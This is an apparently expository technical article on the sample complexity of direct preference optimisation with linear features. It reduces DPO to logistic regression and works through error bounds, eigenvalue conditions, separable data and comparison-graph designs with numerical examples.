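# Direct preference optimisation with linear features: sample complexity and parameter error when the reward model is correct

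## How DPO with linear features becomes logistic regression

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards high-scoring ones. DPO skips both steps and fits the language model directly to the judgements, using the kind of loss function that trains a yes-or-no classifier.

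DPO's sample complexity is the number of comparisons it needs before the trained model comes close to the best attainable one. This number matters because human labels cost money. It is hard to determine for a neural network, partly because the loss can have several minima. The problem is much simpler if a fixed list of numbers describes each response, and the reward and the model's unnormalised log-probabilities are both linear in those numbers. DPO then becomes logistic regression, whose estimation error statisticians understand well.

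### Prompts, responses and preference labels

A prompt x comes from some distribution of prompts, and each prompt has a finite set of possible responses y. A language model gives each response a probability π(y|x). This conditional distribution is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Training starts from a reference policy π0, usually a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning on good examples. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and chooses y⁺ over y⁻. The data set consists of n triples (x, y⁺, y⁻).

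Learning from these picks requires some model of how people make them. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has an unknown reward r*(x,y), and that the probability of preferring y1 to y2 is

exp(r*(x,y1)) / [exp(r*(x,y1)) + exp(r*(x,y2))] = σ(r*(x,y1) − r*(x,y2)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Annotators will therefore sometimes pick the worse response even when the model is exactly right. How often they do so carries the information about how far apart the rewards are.

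### The objective and the policy that maximises it

DPO and the standard form of RLHF share one objective. For a policy π it is

J(π) = average over prompts of [ expected reward of π(·|x) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π0(·|x)) ].

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The KL weight β > 0 sets how strongly departures from π0 are penalised. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because a learned reward is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and because without it the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

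The maximiser has a closed form. Multiply the objective by −1/β, so that the task is now to minimise the average, over responses drawn from π, of

log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) − r*(x,y)/β.

Next define a new policy

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r*(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x), the sum of π0(y|x) · exp(r*(x,y)/β) over all responses y, makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π* into the expression above turns it into log(π(y|x)/π*(y|x)) − log Z(x), and the average of that is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π. The first reaches its minimum, zero, only at π = π*. So π* is the optimal policy, and the same algebra yields an exact identity that will help later with measuring errors:

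J(π*) − J(π) = β · average over prompts of KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x)).

The optimal policy stays near π0 when β is large and puts nearly all its probability on the response with the highest reward when β is close to zero. For example, suppose a prompt has two responses, A with reward 0 and B with reward 1, and π0 gives them probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The optimal policy then chooses B about 40% of the time with β = 1, about 65% with β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% with β = 0.1.

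### From the optimal policy to the DPO loss

Taking logarithms in the formula for π* and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r*(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π0(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

On its own this is of little use, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, far too many to enumerate for a language model. But the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both carry the same term β log Z(x), and it cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the trained model and the reference model can compute. Replacing the unknown π* with a trainable policy πθ, and taking the negative log-likelihood of the observed choices, gives the DPO loss of Rafailov and colleagues:

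Loss(θ) = −(average over the data) log σ( β log(πθ(y⁺|x)/π0(y⁺|x)) − β log(πθ(y⁻|x)/π0(y⁻|x)) ).

The β log Z(x) terms cancel in the logit, the quantity inside σ, because both responses answer the same prompt. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, note that their analysis of reward learning extends easily to comparisons across prompts. DPO does not extend this easily, because a pair from prompts x1 and x2 would leave β log Z(x1) − β log Z(x2) in the logit.

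The setup so far allows any reward function. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if π0 gives every response a positive probability, every reward function has the form β log(π/π0) for some policy π, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Choosing a policy class restricts the reward.

### The linear case

Let φ(x,y) be a feature map: a known vector of d numbers that describes response y to prompt x, of length at most L. Zhu and colleagues have in mind a pretrained language model with its last layer removed, so that φ is the network's internal summary of the text and only the final layer of weights remains to be learned. Suppose the true reward is linear in these features, r*(x,y) = w*·φ(x,y), for an unknown weight vector w*. The optimal policy is then proportional to π0(y|x) · exp(w*·φ(x,y)/β), which suggests the class of policies

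πθ(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp((θ − θ0)·φ(x,y)) / Zθ(x),

with Zθ(x) again the normaliser. Setting θ = θ0 recovers π0. If π0 is itself proportional to exp(θ0·φ), then πθ is proportional to exp(θ·φ), the log-linear policy of the literature. Matching the exponent with that of the optimal policy gives

θ* = θ0 + w*/β.

For the loss, take the log-ratio of πθ to π0. It equals (θ − θ0)·φ(x,y) − log Zθ(x), and the normaliser cancels between the two responses just as Z(x) did. Write Δ = φ(x,y⁺) − φ(x,y⁻) for the feature difference of a comparison. The DPO logit is

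β(θ − θ0)·Δ.

Substituting w = β(θ − θ0) turns the logit into w·Δ and the loss into the average of −log σ(w·Δ), in which β and π0 no longer appear. This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, with true parameter w*. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) states as a formal proposition that dividing the logistic regression estimate by β and adding θ0 gives the DPO estimate.

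In a gradient step, each pair pushes w in the direction Δ with weight 1 − σ(w·Δ), which is the current fit's probability that the annotator would have chosen the other response. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently therefore hardly change w.

Two consequences follow from the change of variable. If ŵ is the fitted reward parameter and θ̂ = θ0 + ŵ/β the fitted policy parameter, then

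θ̂ − θ* = (ŵ − w*)/β.

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default, and at that value an error of 0.05 in the reward parameter is an error of 0.5 in the policy parameter. Bounds on θ̂ and ŵ can therefore look very different for the same fit.

The other consequence is that RLHF and DPO can give the same policy. With a linear reward model, the first stage of RLHF solves the same logistic regression and finds the same ŵ, provided that both methods search over matching sets of parameters. The second stage, if solved exactly, returns the policy proportional to π0 · exp(ŵ·φ/β), which is the DPO policy. Any statistical advantage of one method over the other must therefore come from something outside this idealised setting, such as a correction for uncertainty or a mismatch between reward and policy.

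*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) gives a logit that omits the factor β from the reference model's log-ratio. The paper's starting loss has β on both terms, and the reduction requires it on the reference term too.

A real network's policy has approximately this linear form if it stays close to its starting point. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) expands the implicit reward β log(πθ/π0) around θ0 and obtains a linear function of θ − θ0 plus a second-order remainder, with the gradient of the log-probability in place of φ.

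### What comparisons cannot reveal

Suppose two reward functions differ by an amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt. The difference in reward between any two responses to the same prompt is then the same under both functions, so they predict the same labels, and no amount of comparison data can distinguish them. Annotators comparing two answers to a question can establish that one is better, but not that both are poor.

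Preference data cannot identify a term f(x) added to the reward, but this term does not affect the optimal policy. It multiplies every π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) by the same factor, which the normaliser removes. The scale of the reward is identifiable, however, because doubling w* makes annotators more consistent, which is detectable in a large enough sample.

In the linear model, a feature that depends only on the prompt contributes zero to every Δ, so its weight never enters the loss. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) includes a simulation with such features. Its feature vector concatenates a prompt vector, a response vector and their elementwise product, so the first third of the coordinates cancels in every comparison.

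Theorems about parameter error need a convention for such directions, because the error in an invisible weight could be arbitrarily large. Zhu and colleagues require the parameter's coordinates to sum to zero, and several later papers adopt this condition. It is the natural choice when there is one prompt and each response has its own parameter. It is less satisfactory for general features, because it removes only one direction, which may have nothing to do with the prompt, and may leave other invisible directions in place. Han and colleagues instead restrict the parameter to the span of the feature differences of all admissible pairs, which removes exactly the invisible directions.

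These directions differ from ones that the data set happens to miss. If the two responses in every compared pair have equal length, the data contain no information about the reward for length. But length does vary among the responses a policy can produce, so an error in its weight will change the policy.

### Covariance and eigenvalues

The data covariance Σ records how much the comparisons vary in each direction of feature space. It is the average of ΔΔᵀ, a d-by-d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the average of Δi·Δj. (Strictly it is a second-moment matrix, since nobody subtracts the mean. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses flips the sign of Δ and leaves ΔΔᵀ as it was.) For a vector v of length one,

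v·Σv = average of (v·Δ)²,

the mean squared difference between compared responses along the direction v.

An eigenvector of Σ is a direction v that Σ scales without turning, so Σv = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. Since Σ is symmetric, it has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue measures the variation along its eigenvector. The minimum eigenvalue is the variation in the direction the data cover least.

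Suppose there are two features, politeness and detail. In 90% of pairs, the responses differ by one unit of politeness and not at all in detail, and in the other 10% the reverse is true. Then Σ has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1, and the weight on detail is harder to estimate because fewer pairs differ in detail. Now suppose the politer response is always more detailed too, with a difference of one unit in each feature. Both features vary in every pair, so checking them one at a time would reveal no problem. However, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, so the data determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. This is why the theorems use the eigenvalues of Σ rather than the variance of each feature.

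The smallest eigenvalue of Σ is at most 4L²/d, a bound that shrinks as the dimension d grows. This is because the d eigenvalues sum to the average squared length of Δ, which is at most 4L².

Han and colleagues differentiate the logit with respect to θ rather than w, so their covariance matrix includes a factor of β². When β = 0.1, its eigenvalues are one hundredth of those of Σ for the same comparisons.

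### The assumptions

The standard analysis combines the following conditions. When the reward, the policy class and the label model are all correct, the problem is well-specified.

- Known, fixed features. The learner has φ in advance and it does not change during training. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that in InstructGPT, an early RLHF system from OpenAI, the features could go on changing while the reward model trained.
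- Linear reward. The true reward is w*·φ(x,y), up to a term that depends on the prompt alone, and the policy class contains the resulting optimal policy. Nika and colleagues allow separate features for reward and policy, and then have to assume both parts.
- Bradley-Terry labels. Annotators choose with exactly the logistic probabilities above. In the film-review experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, a sentiment classifier supplied the labels and always favoured the review it scored higher, so the randomness that the model presupposes was absent.
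- Independent comparisons. Each prompt and pair is a fresh draw from one distribution, and one label has no influence on another. The same experiment made six pairs out of four responses per prompt, and pairs that share a response are not independent draws.
- Bounded parameters. The length of w* (or of θ) is at most B, which limits the reward differences and keeps the preference probabilities away from 0 and 1, where the logistic function is nearly flat and labels carry little information. A bound B on θ and θ0 translates into a bound of 2βB on w, so the two versions of the assumption are not interchangeable.
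- Exact minimisation. The estimate is a true minimiser of the loss over the allowed parameters. With linear features this is a mild demand, since the loss is convex and has no false minima.
- Enough data variation. The minimum eigenvalue of Σ is positive, at least within the identifiable subspace. Some theorems avoid this condition by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ, at the price of an extra error term.

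Under these conditions, the error of ŵ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Of the ways these conditions can fail, a wrong linear model changes the meaning of the result the most.

### Four measures of error

Theorems on DPO bound several different quantities, and results that appear to disagree are often about different ones.

The data norm of the error v = ŵ − w* is the square root of v·Σv. By the formula for v·Σv, this is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward difference, over pairs like those in the data set. It is the easiest measure of error to bound, because it leaves out error in directions where the pairs in the data never differ. In the example where politeness and detail always move together, the data norm of the error can be zero even when the estimates of the two weights are far off.

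The Euclidean norm of v weights every direction equally. It is at most the data norm divided by the square root of the minimum eigenvalue. With eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1, the Euclidean error can be as large as about 0.32 when the data norm is 0.1, and with a zero eigenvalue it can be arbitrarily large. For the policy parameter θ, both norms are multiplied by 1/β.

Parameter errors matter only through their effect on the learned policy π̂. The regularised gap J(π*) − J(π̂) is how far π̂ falls short of π* on the objective that DPO is meant to optimise. By the identity above, this gap equals β times the average KL divergence from π̂ to π*, so it is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree.

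The reward gap is the difference in expected reward between a policy and a comparison policy, without the KL penalty. It is undefined until the comparison policy is specified, which varies between papers.

| Work | Gap | Comparison policy |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Reward gap | The policy that always gives the highest-reward response |
| Nika and colleagues | Reward gap, with the regularised gap as a step towards it | The best policy without a KL penalty |
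| Zhou and colleagues | Reward gap | π* for DPO |
| Han and colleagues | Regularised gap | π* |

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) also measures the reward gap against π*, so the gap can be negative. In the earlier example with responses A and B, π* chooses B 65% of the time when β = 0.5. A badly fitted policy that chooses B 90% of the time earns more reward than π*, and its reward gap is −0.25. Its regularised gap is positive, about 0.08, because it has moved further from π0 than the extra reward justifies. The best policy without a penalty always chooses B. Measured against that policy, DPO has a reward gap of 0.35 even when it recovers π* exactly, and more data will not reduce it.

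The two gaps also shrink at different rates. Near the optimum, the regularised gap is proportional to the square of the parameter error, because π* maximises the regularised objective and the slope there is zero. The reward gap against π* is generally proportional to the error itself, because the slope of the expected reward at π* is generally not zero. Cutting the parameter error to a tenth therefore cuts the regularised gap to about a hundredth and the reward gap to about a tenth. The same estimator on the same data can have a rate of 1/n for the regularised gap and 1/√n for the reward gap.

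## How far the fitted reward parameter is from the truth

With linear features, DPO estimates the reward parameter by logistic regression, so its accuracy depends on how far the regression estimate ŵ lands from w*. The standard bound on that distance is Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues. Write v = ŵ − w* for the error. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√(v·(Σ + λI)v) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ).

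C is a universal constant and I is the identity matrix. The curvature constant γ is a lower bound on the slope of the logistic function over all reward differences the allowed parameters can produce. The number λ is a free choice in the analysis and does not affect ŵ, which minimises the ordinary loss over parameters of length at most B. If the compared pairs vary in every direction, λ can be zero. When λ = 0, the left side is the data norm of the error, and the bound becomes (C/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

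Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features doubles the number of comparisons needed. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.5% barely changes that number when d is in the thousands, because log(1/δ) rises only from 3.0 to 5.3. The lemma treats the compared pairs as fixed, so only the labels are random. It generalises a theorem in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2016), which covers the case where every response has its own parameter.

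### The proof

Fix the order of the two responses in each pair before anyone labels it, and let Δi now be the features of the first response minus those of the second. (This may flip some signs relative to the earlier definition, but Σ stays the same.) Let ti be 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. Under the Bradley-Terry model ti has mean σ(w*·Δi), so the label noise

εi = ti − σ(w*·Δi)

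averages zero. Its variance is σ(w*·Δi) · (1 − σ(w*·Δi)), which is also the slope σ′(w*·Δi) of the logistic function at that point. The variance is at most 1/4.

The proof starts with the gradient of the loss at the true parameter, which is

g = −(average of εi Δi over the n comparisons).

With unlimited data, the noise would cancel, g would be zero and w* would minimise the loss. Noise in a finite sample doesn't cancel completely, so g is small but not zero, and the minimum shifts away from w*.

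In a direction where the pairs hardly differ, the Δi are small and so is the noise in the gradient. It makes sense, then, to measure g relative to the variation in each direction, by g·Σ⁻¹g. The noise terms are independent, so the cross terms average out and

average of g·Σ⁻¹g = (1/n²) · sum of σ′(w*·Δi) · (Δi·Σ⁻¹Δi) ≤ (1/(4n)) · trace(Σ⁻¹Σ) = d/(4n).

The eigenvalues of Σ cancel, leaving only the number of directions, d. Zhu and colleagues use a Bernstein-type inequality for quadratic forms to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, g·Σ⁻¹g is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n.

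The next ingredient is curvature. The second derivative of −log σ(z) is

σ′(z) = 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)),

which peaks at 1/4 when z = 0 and falls towards zero on both sides. A feature vector has length at most L, so a feature difference has length at most 2L. With w of length at most B, the reward difference w·Δ lies between −2LB and 2LB, and the slope is never below

γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)).

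The second derivative of the loss along v is the average of σ′(w·Δi) · (v·Δi)², which is at least γ · v·Σv. Taylor's theorem then gives

Loss(w* + v) ≥ Loss(w*) + g·v + (γ/2) · v·Σv.

This property is strong convexity in the data norm, which means that moving away from w* raises the loss at least in proportion to the square of the resulting change in predicted reward differences.

Finally, ŵ minimises the loss over a set that contains w*, so Loss(ŵ) ≤ Loss(w*). Combining this with the previous line and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

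(γ/2) · v·Σv ≤ −g·v ≤ √(g·Σ⁻¹g) · √(v·Σv).

Dividing both ends by √(v·Σv) gives √(v·Σv) ≤ (2/γ) · √(g·Σ⁻¹g). Substituting the average computed above shows that the root-mean-square data norm of the error is at most (1/γ) · √(d/n). If the optimiser stops when the loss is η above its minimum, the same algebra adds at most √(2η/γ) to this bound.

The printed proof drops the factor 1/2 from Taylor's theorem, which is harmless because C absorbs it. A more serious discrepancy is that the lemma's statement has LB in the exponents of γ, while the proof correctly has 2LB. When reward differences can reach 5, the stated formula gives 1/γ² ≈ 203 and the correct one gives about 22,600.

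### Three responses

Suppose one prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with features (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and the true parameter is w* = (1,1). A has reward 0, and B and C each have reward 1. Of n = 10,000 comparisons, 9,900 are between A and B and 100 are between A and C.

The two weights separate in this design. The first is the log-odds that B beats A, and only the 9,900 A–B comparisons carry information about it. The second is the log-odds that C beats A, for which there are 100 comparisons. In large samples, a log-odds estimate from m comparisons has variance 1/(m · slope). The slope at a reward difference of 1 is 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197, so the standard errors are

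1/√(9,900 × 0.197) ≈ 0.023 and 1/√(100 × 0.197) ≈ 0.226.

A direct count confirms the second figure. C should win about 73 of its 100 comparisons, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The estimated weight is 0.80 if it wins 69 and 1.21 if it wins 77.

For these 10,000 labels, Σ is diagonal with entries 0.99 and 0.01. The typical data norm of the error is √(0.99 × 0.0227² + 0.01 × 0.2255²) ≈ 0.032, and the typical Euclidean norm is √(0.0227² + 0.2255²) ≈ 0.227.

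| A–B and A–C comparisons | Standard error, first weight | Standard error, second weight | Data norm | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 and 100 | 0.023 | 0.226 | 0.032 | 0.227 |
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.045 |

The split changes the Euclidean error by a factor of five but does not change the error in the data norm. A rare comparison leaves a large error, but the data norm gives that error a correspondingly small weight, so the two effects cancel, as in the proof.

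The general bound is looser than these figures. With L = 1 and B = √2 (the smallest B that admits w*), 1/γ is about 19 and (1/γ) · √(d/n) is 0.27, more than eight times the actual data norm.

Under the lopsided split with β = 0.1, the Euclidean error in DPO's policy parameter is 2.27, ten times the error in the reward parameter. The distance from θ0 to θ* grows by the same factor, to 14.1, so the relative error is 16% for both parameters.

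### From the data norm to the Euclidean norm

A small error in the data norm guarantees little about responses that the data seldom compare, and a policy may favour those responses. Zhu and colleagues use this to construct a case where the greedy policy fails at every sample size. Many theorems therefore also bound the Euclidean error, which is at most the error in the data norm divided by √s_min, where s_min is the minimum eigenvalue of Σ.

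In the example, this conversion gives a bound of 0.032/√0.01 = 0.32, while the actual value is 0.227. The bound is larger because it allows for the worst case, in which all of the data-norm error lies in the weakest direction. Here, only half of the squared data-norm error lies in that direction.

A sharper formula holds for large samples if every pair has the same slope h. The mean squared Euclidean error is then the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues, divided by hn. For the example, this is (1/0.99 + 1/0.01)/(0.197 × 10,000) = 0.051, whose square root is 0.227. When one direction is much weaker than the rest, the minimum eigenvalue contributes most of this sum, but the other directions also add to the error.

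Converting to the Euclidean norm also introduces a second factor of d. The bound on the squared error is of order d/(γ²n · s_min), and s_min is at most 4L²/d, so even in the best case the bound is of order d²/(L²γ²n).

Real feature maps have large d. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives feature dimensions of 768 for the small version of GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. If L = 1, the minimum eigenvalue cannot exceed 0.0052, 0.00098 and 0.00033 respectively.

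Doubling every feature quadruples the eigenvalues and so halves the error, but it also halves w*, so the error relative to w* does not change. In the most favourable case, where the features vary equally in all directions and every pair is evenly matched, the large-sample mean squared error of the unconstrained estimate is d²/(L²n). With L = B = 1 and d = 4,096, it takes about 16.8 million comparisons to bring the root mean squared error down to 1, the greatest length w* can have.

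This calculation may overstate the prediction error. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie near a low-dimensional surface. If so, the features vary much in only a few directions, and the error measured in the data norm can become small with far fewer samples than the Euclidean error requires.

### When the data miss a direction

If Σ has a zero eigenvalue, Σ⁻¹ does not exist and the proof above fails. Zhu and colleagues therefore use Σ + λI in both norms, which adds λ times the squared length of v to the quantity they must bound. Both ŵ and w* have length at most B, so v has length at most 2B and the extra term is at most 4λB². The λB² term in the lemma therefore comes from the assumed bound on the parameters, not from the labels.

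The effect is easiest to see one direction at a time. Along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue s, the lemma implies

error ≤ C · √( [ (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ] / (s + λ) ).

Zhu and colleagues suggest setting λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), which makes the two terms in the bracket equal. The bound is then C · B · √(2λ/(s + λ)). Where s is much larger than λ, the bound shrinks at the usual 1/√n rate. Where s is zero, it stays at √2 · C · B however many comparisons there are, which is no more informative than knowing that both parameters have length at most B. So λ is roughly the value of s above which the data help to estimate the parameter in a given direction, and this threshold falls in proportion to 1/n.

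Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, remove the λB² term by requiring s_min > 0. For linear rewards their bound on the same norm is

((s_min + λ)/(γ · s_min)) · √( (d + 2√(d log(2/δ)) + 2 log(2/δ))/n ).

At λ = 0, the newer bound has the same rate as the lemma of Zhu and colleagues, with explicit constants instead of C. For a fixed positive λ, it goes to infinity as s_min approaches zero, whereas the older bound stays finite. In the linear case, the newer bound is therefore an improvement only when the data cover every direction.

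### Sample and population covariance

Σ has so far been the average over the n pairs in the data set. To say something about future pairs from the same source, one needs the population covariance, the average over the distribution that generates the pairs. Let s_pop be its minimum eigenvalue. A standard tool called the matrix Chernoff inequality shows that if

n ≥ (32L²/s_pop) · log(d/δ),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample covariance is at least half the population covariance in every direction at once. The data norm over future pairs is then at most √2 times the data norm over the sample. Because s_pop is at most 4L²/d, the condition always demands at least 8d · log(d/δ) comparisons.

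In the three-response example, the feature differences have length 1 instead of the maximum 2L = 2, and the requirement is 800 · log(2/δ) comparisons, or about 3,000 for δ = 5%. The sample must include the rare A–C pair often enough. With 300 random draws, there is a 5% chance of getting no A–C pair. The sample covariance is then singular even though the population covariance is not, and the labels contain no information about C.

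### Separable data

The bound B on the length of w also keeps the estimate finite. Suppose the three-response data set has 500 comparisons, five of them between A and C. There is a 21% chance that C wins all five. If it does, every increase in the second weight makes the observed labels more probable, so without a bound the estimate of that weight is infinite.

*Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) explains that, if the feature differences span the whole space, a finite unconstrained estimate exists exactly when the data are not linearly separable. Preference data are separable if some nonzero parameter w gives the chosen response at least as high a reward as the rejected one in every comparison. Scaling up such a w never increases the loss, so the loss has no finite minimiser.

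*On functional logistic regression* (2018) traces the detailed study of this problem to Albert and Anderson (1984) and cites earlier work by Silvapulle (1981). It distinguishes complete separation from quasi-complete separation, in which some observations lie on the dividing surface. The separation in the example is quasi-complete because w = (0,1) ranks all five A–C pairs correctly but gives A and B equal rewards.

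With the bound B, a minimiser always exists, but for separable data it lies on the boundary of the allowed set, and its length depends more on the choice of B than on the labels. Without the bound, ŵ diverges on such data, and no KL weight β keeps the DPO policy's parameters finite, because DPO obtains them by dividing ŵ by β.

Separation becomes less likely as n grows, and Chardon and colleagues find the exact order of the sample size needed to avoid it in one favourable case, where the feature differences are Gaussian with identity covariance. A finite estimate exists with probability at least 1 − δ once n exceeds a constant times B(d + log(1/δ)), where B is the larger of e ≈ 2.72 and the length of w*. This guarantee fails when n is below a smaller constant times the same quantity. Above the larger threshold, the expected logistic loss of ŵ exceeds that of w* by at most a constant times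 (d + log(1/δ))/n, with no factor exponential in B.

Gaussian differences are favourable because they include many pairs with similar rewards, where either response might win. Chardon and colleagues note that an exponential dependence on B is unavoidable if the covariates are only assumed to have light tails. For instance, if every pair has a reward difference of 5, the worse response wins about once in 150 comparisons, and the data are separable until it does.

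### The cost of the worst-case slope

The curvature constant γ can easily dominate the bound, because the required number of comparisons scales with 1/γ², which grows quickly with the largest reward difference the model allows.

| Largest reward difference | Probability that the better response wins | 1/γ | 1/γ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 26 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 91 |
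| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 485 million |

One of the two factors of 1/γ can reflect a real increase in error. If every pair in the data had a reward difference of 5, the large-sample squared data norm of the error would be about 150 · d/n, compared with 4 · d/n for evenly matched pairs. The second factor comes from the proof, which uses the smallest possible slope for the curvature and the largest possible slope, 1/4, for the variance of the noise, although no single pair can have both.

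*Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020) identifies the same looseness in a related problem. In a logistic bandit, an algorithm repeatedly chooses an option and observes a yes-or-no outcome whose probability is a logistic function of the option's features. Earlier bounds on the algorithm's total loss relative to the best choices contained a factor κ, which corresponds to 1/γ. In online advertising, where a user might click on one advertisement in a thousand, κ is around 1,000.

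The remedy relies on a property called self-concordance. The second derivative of the logistic function is σ″ = σ′ · (1 − 2σ), so its absolute value never exceeds the slope σ′. The logarithm of the slope therefore changes at a rate of at most 1, and the slopes at two points a distance r apart differ by a factor of at most e^r. *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) uses this to show that the average slope between the two points is at least 1/(1 + r) times the slope at either end. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026), a more recent analysis of logistic bandits, uses the same inequalities.

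The argument carries over to DPO's regression. Let H be the average of σ′(w*·Δi) ΔiΔiᵀ, a version of Σ that gives each pair a weight equal to its true slope. Let r be the largest error in any predicted reward difference in the data. The loss is convex and ŵ minimises it over a convex set containing w*, so the loss cannot initially decrease as one moves from ŵ towards w*. Together with the bound on average slopes, this gives

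v·Hv/(1 + r) ≤ −g·v ≤ √(g·H⁻¹g) · √(v·Hv).

The covariance of g is exactly H/n, because the variance of each label equals the slope of the logistic function at that comparison. The average of g·H⁻¹g is therefore d/n. Since √(v·Hv) is at most (1 + r)√(g·H⁻¹g), and the root-mean-square value of √(g·H⁻¹g) is √(d/n), the curvature constant no longer appears in the bound.

Converting back to the ordinary data norm introduces one factor of 1/γ, since H is at least γΣ. The squared error is then of order ((1 + r)²/γ) · d/n. If reward differences can reach 5, r could be as large as 10, which makes the multiplier on d/n about 18,200, little better than 22,600. If the data are good enough to hold r to 1, the multiplier is 600, and it falls to 150 as r approaches zero. The local analysis therefore improves the bound much only when the estimate is already reasonably accurate.

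Faury and colleagues reach similar conclusions for bandits, where the analysis is harder because each choice depends on earlier outcomes. Their first algorithm reduces the factor κ in the regret bound to √κ. Their second removes κ from the leading term, which grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. The factor remains in a term that grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

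### One parameter per response

The role of the eigenvalues is clearest in the tabular case that Shah and colleagues studied. There are d items, which here would be the possible responses to a single prompt, and each has its own reward. The feature vector of response j has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, so Δ contains one 1, one −1 and otherwise zeros. Draw a graph with the responses as nodes and an edge between any two that annotators compare. Σ is then the graph's Laplacian matrix, with each edge counted in proportion to its share of the comparisons, and

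v·Σv = sum over pairs (j,k) of (share of comparisons) · (vj − vk)².

This matrix always has a zero eigenvalue, because adding the same constant to every reward does not change the comparison probabilities. The sum-to-zero condition fixes this constant if the graph is connected. If the graph has two separate parts, the data do not determine how rewards in one part relate to those in the other.

Shah and colleagues bound the squared parameter error, measured in the data norm, from above and below. Logistic regression achieves a squared error of at most a constant times (ζ²/γ²) · d/n. Once n is large enough, no estimator can guarantee better than a constant times (1/ζ) · d/n over all the allowed rewards. Here γ is the logistic function's slope at the largest reward difference, and ζ = 1/(4γ) is the ratio of its slope at zero to γ. The d/n rate is therefore optimal, although the gap between the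 two bounds widens exponentially with the reward range.

The paper treats γ and ζ as fixed numbers and gives γ = 0.25 and ζ = 1.43 as an example for rewards between −1 and 1. But under its definitions, the values for that range are γ = 0.105 and ζ = 2.38, because the slope bound must hold for reward differences up to 2. This raises the multiplier ζ²/γ² from 33 to about 514.

For the squared Euclidean error, the upper bound is of order d/(s₂n), where s₂ is the smallest eigenvalue apart from the unavoidable zero. The lower bound is at least of order d²/n whichever pairs are compared. The squared length of Δ is always 2, so the d − 1 remaining eigenvalues sum to 2 and s₂ is at most 2/(d − 1). In this setting, therefore, no estimator can avoid the d² factor that came from the bound on the minimum eigenvalue.

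Some sets of pairs give much less accurate estimates of the reward parameter than others. Shah and colleagues give eigenvalues for several standard graphs. The table evaluates three of them for 100 responses, with the comparisons spread evenly over the edges.

| Which pairs annotators compare | s₂ | Sum of reciprocal eigenvalues | Squared Euclidean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 0.020 | 4,900 | d²/n |
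| One response against each of the others | 0.010 | 9,700 | d²/n |
| Each response against the next in a chain | 0.00001 | 165,000 | between d³/n and d⁴/n |

Comparing every response with a single baseline is nearly as good as comparing every pair. The chain is much worse, because the error in the reward difference between its two ends accumulates over 99 links. In simulations by Shah and colleagues that used a normal curve instead of the logistic one, the complete and baseline designs also had the lowest errors, and the chain was among the worst.

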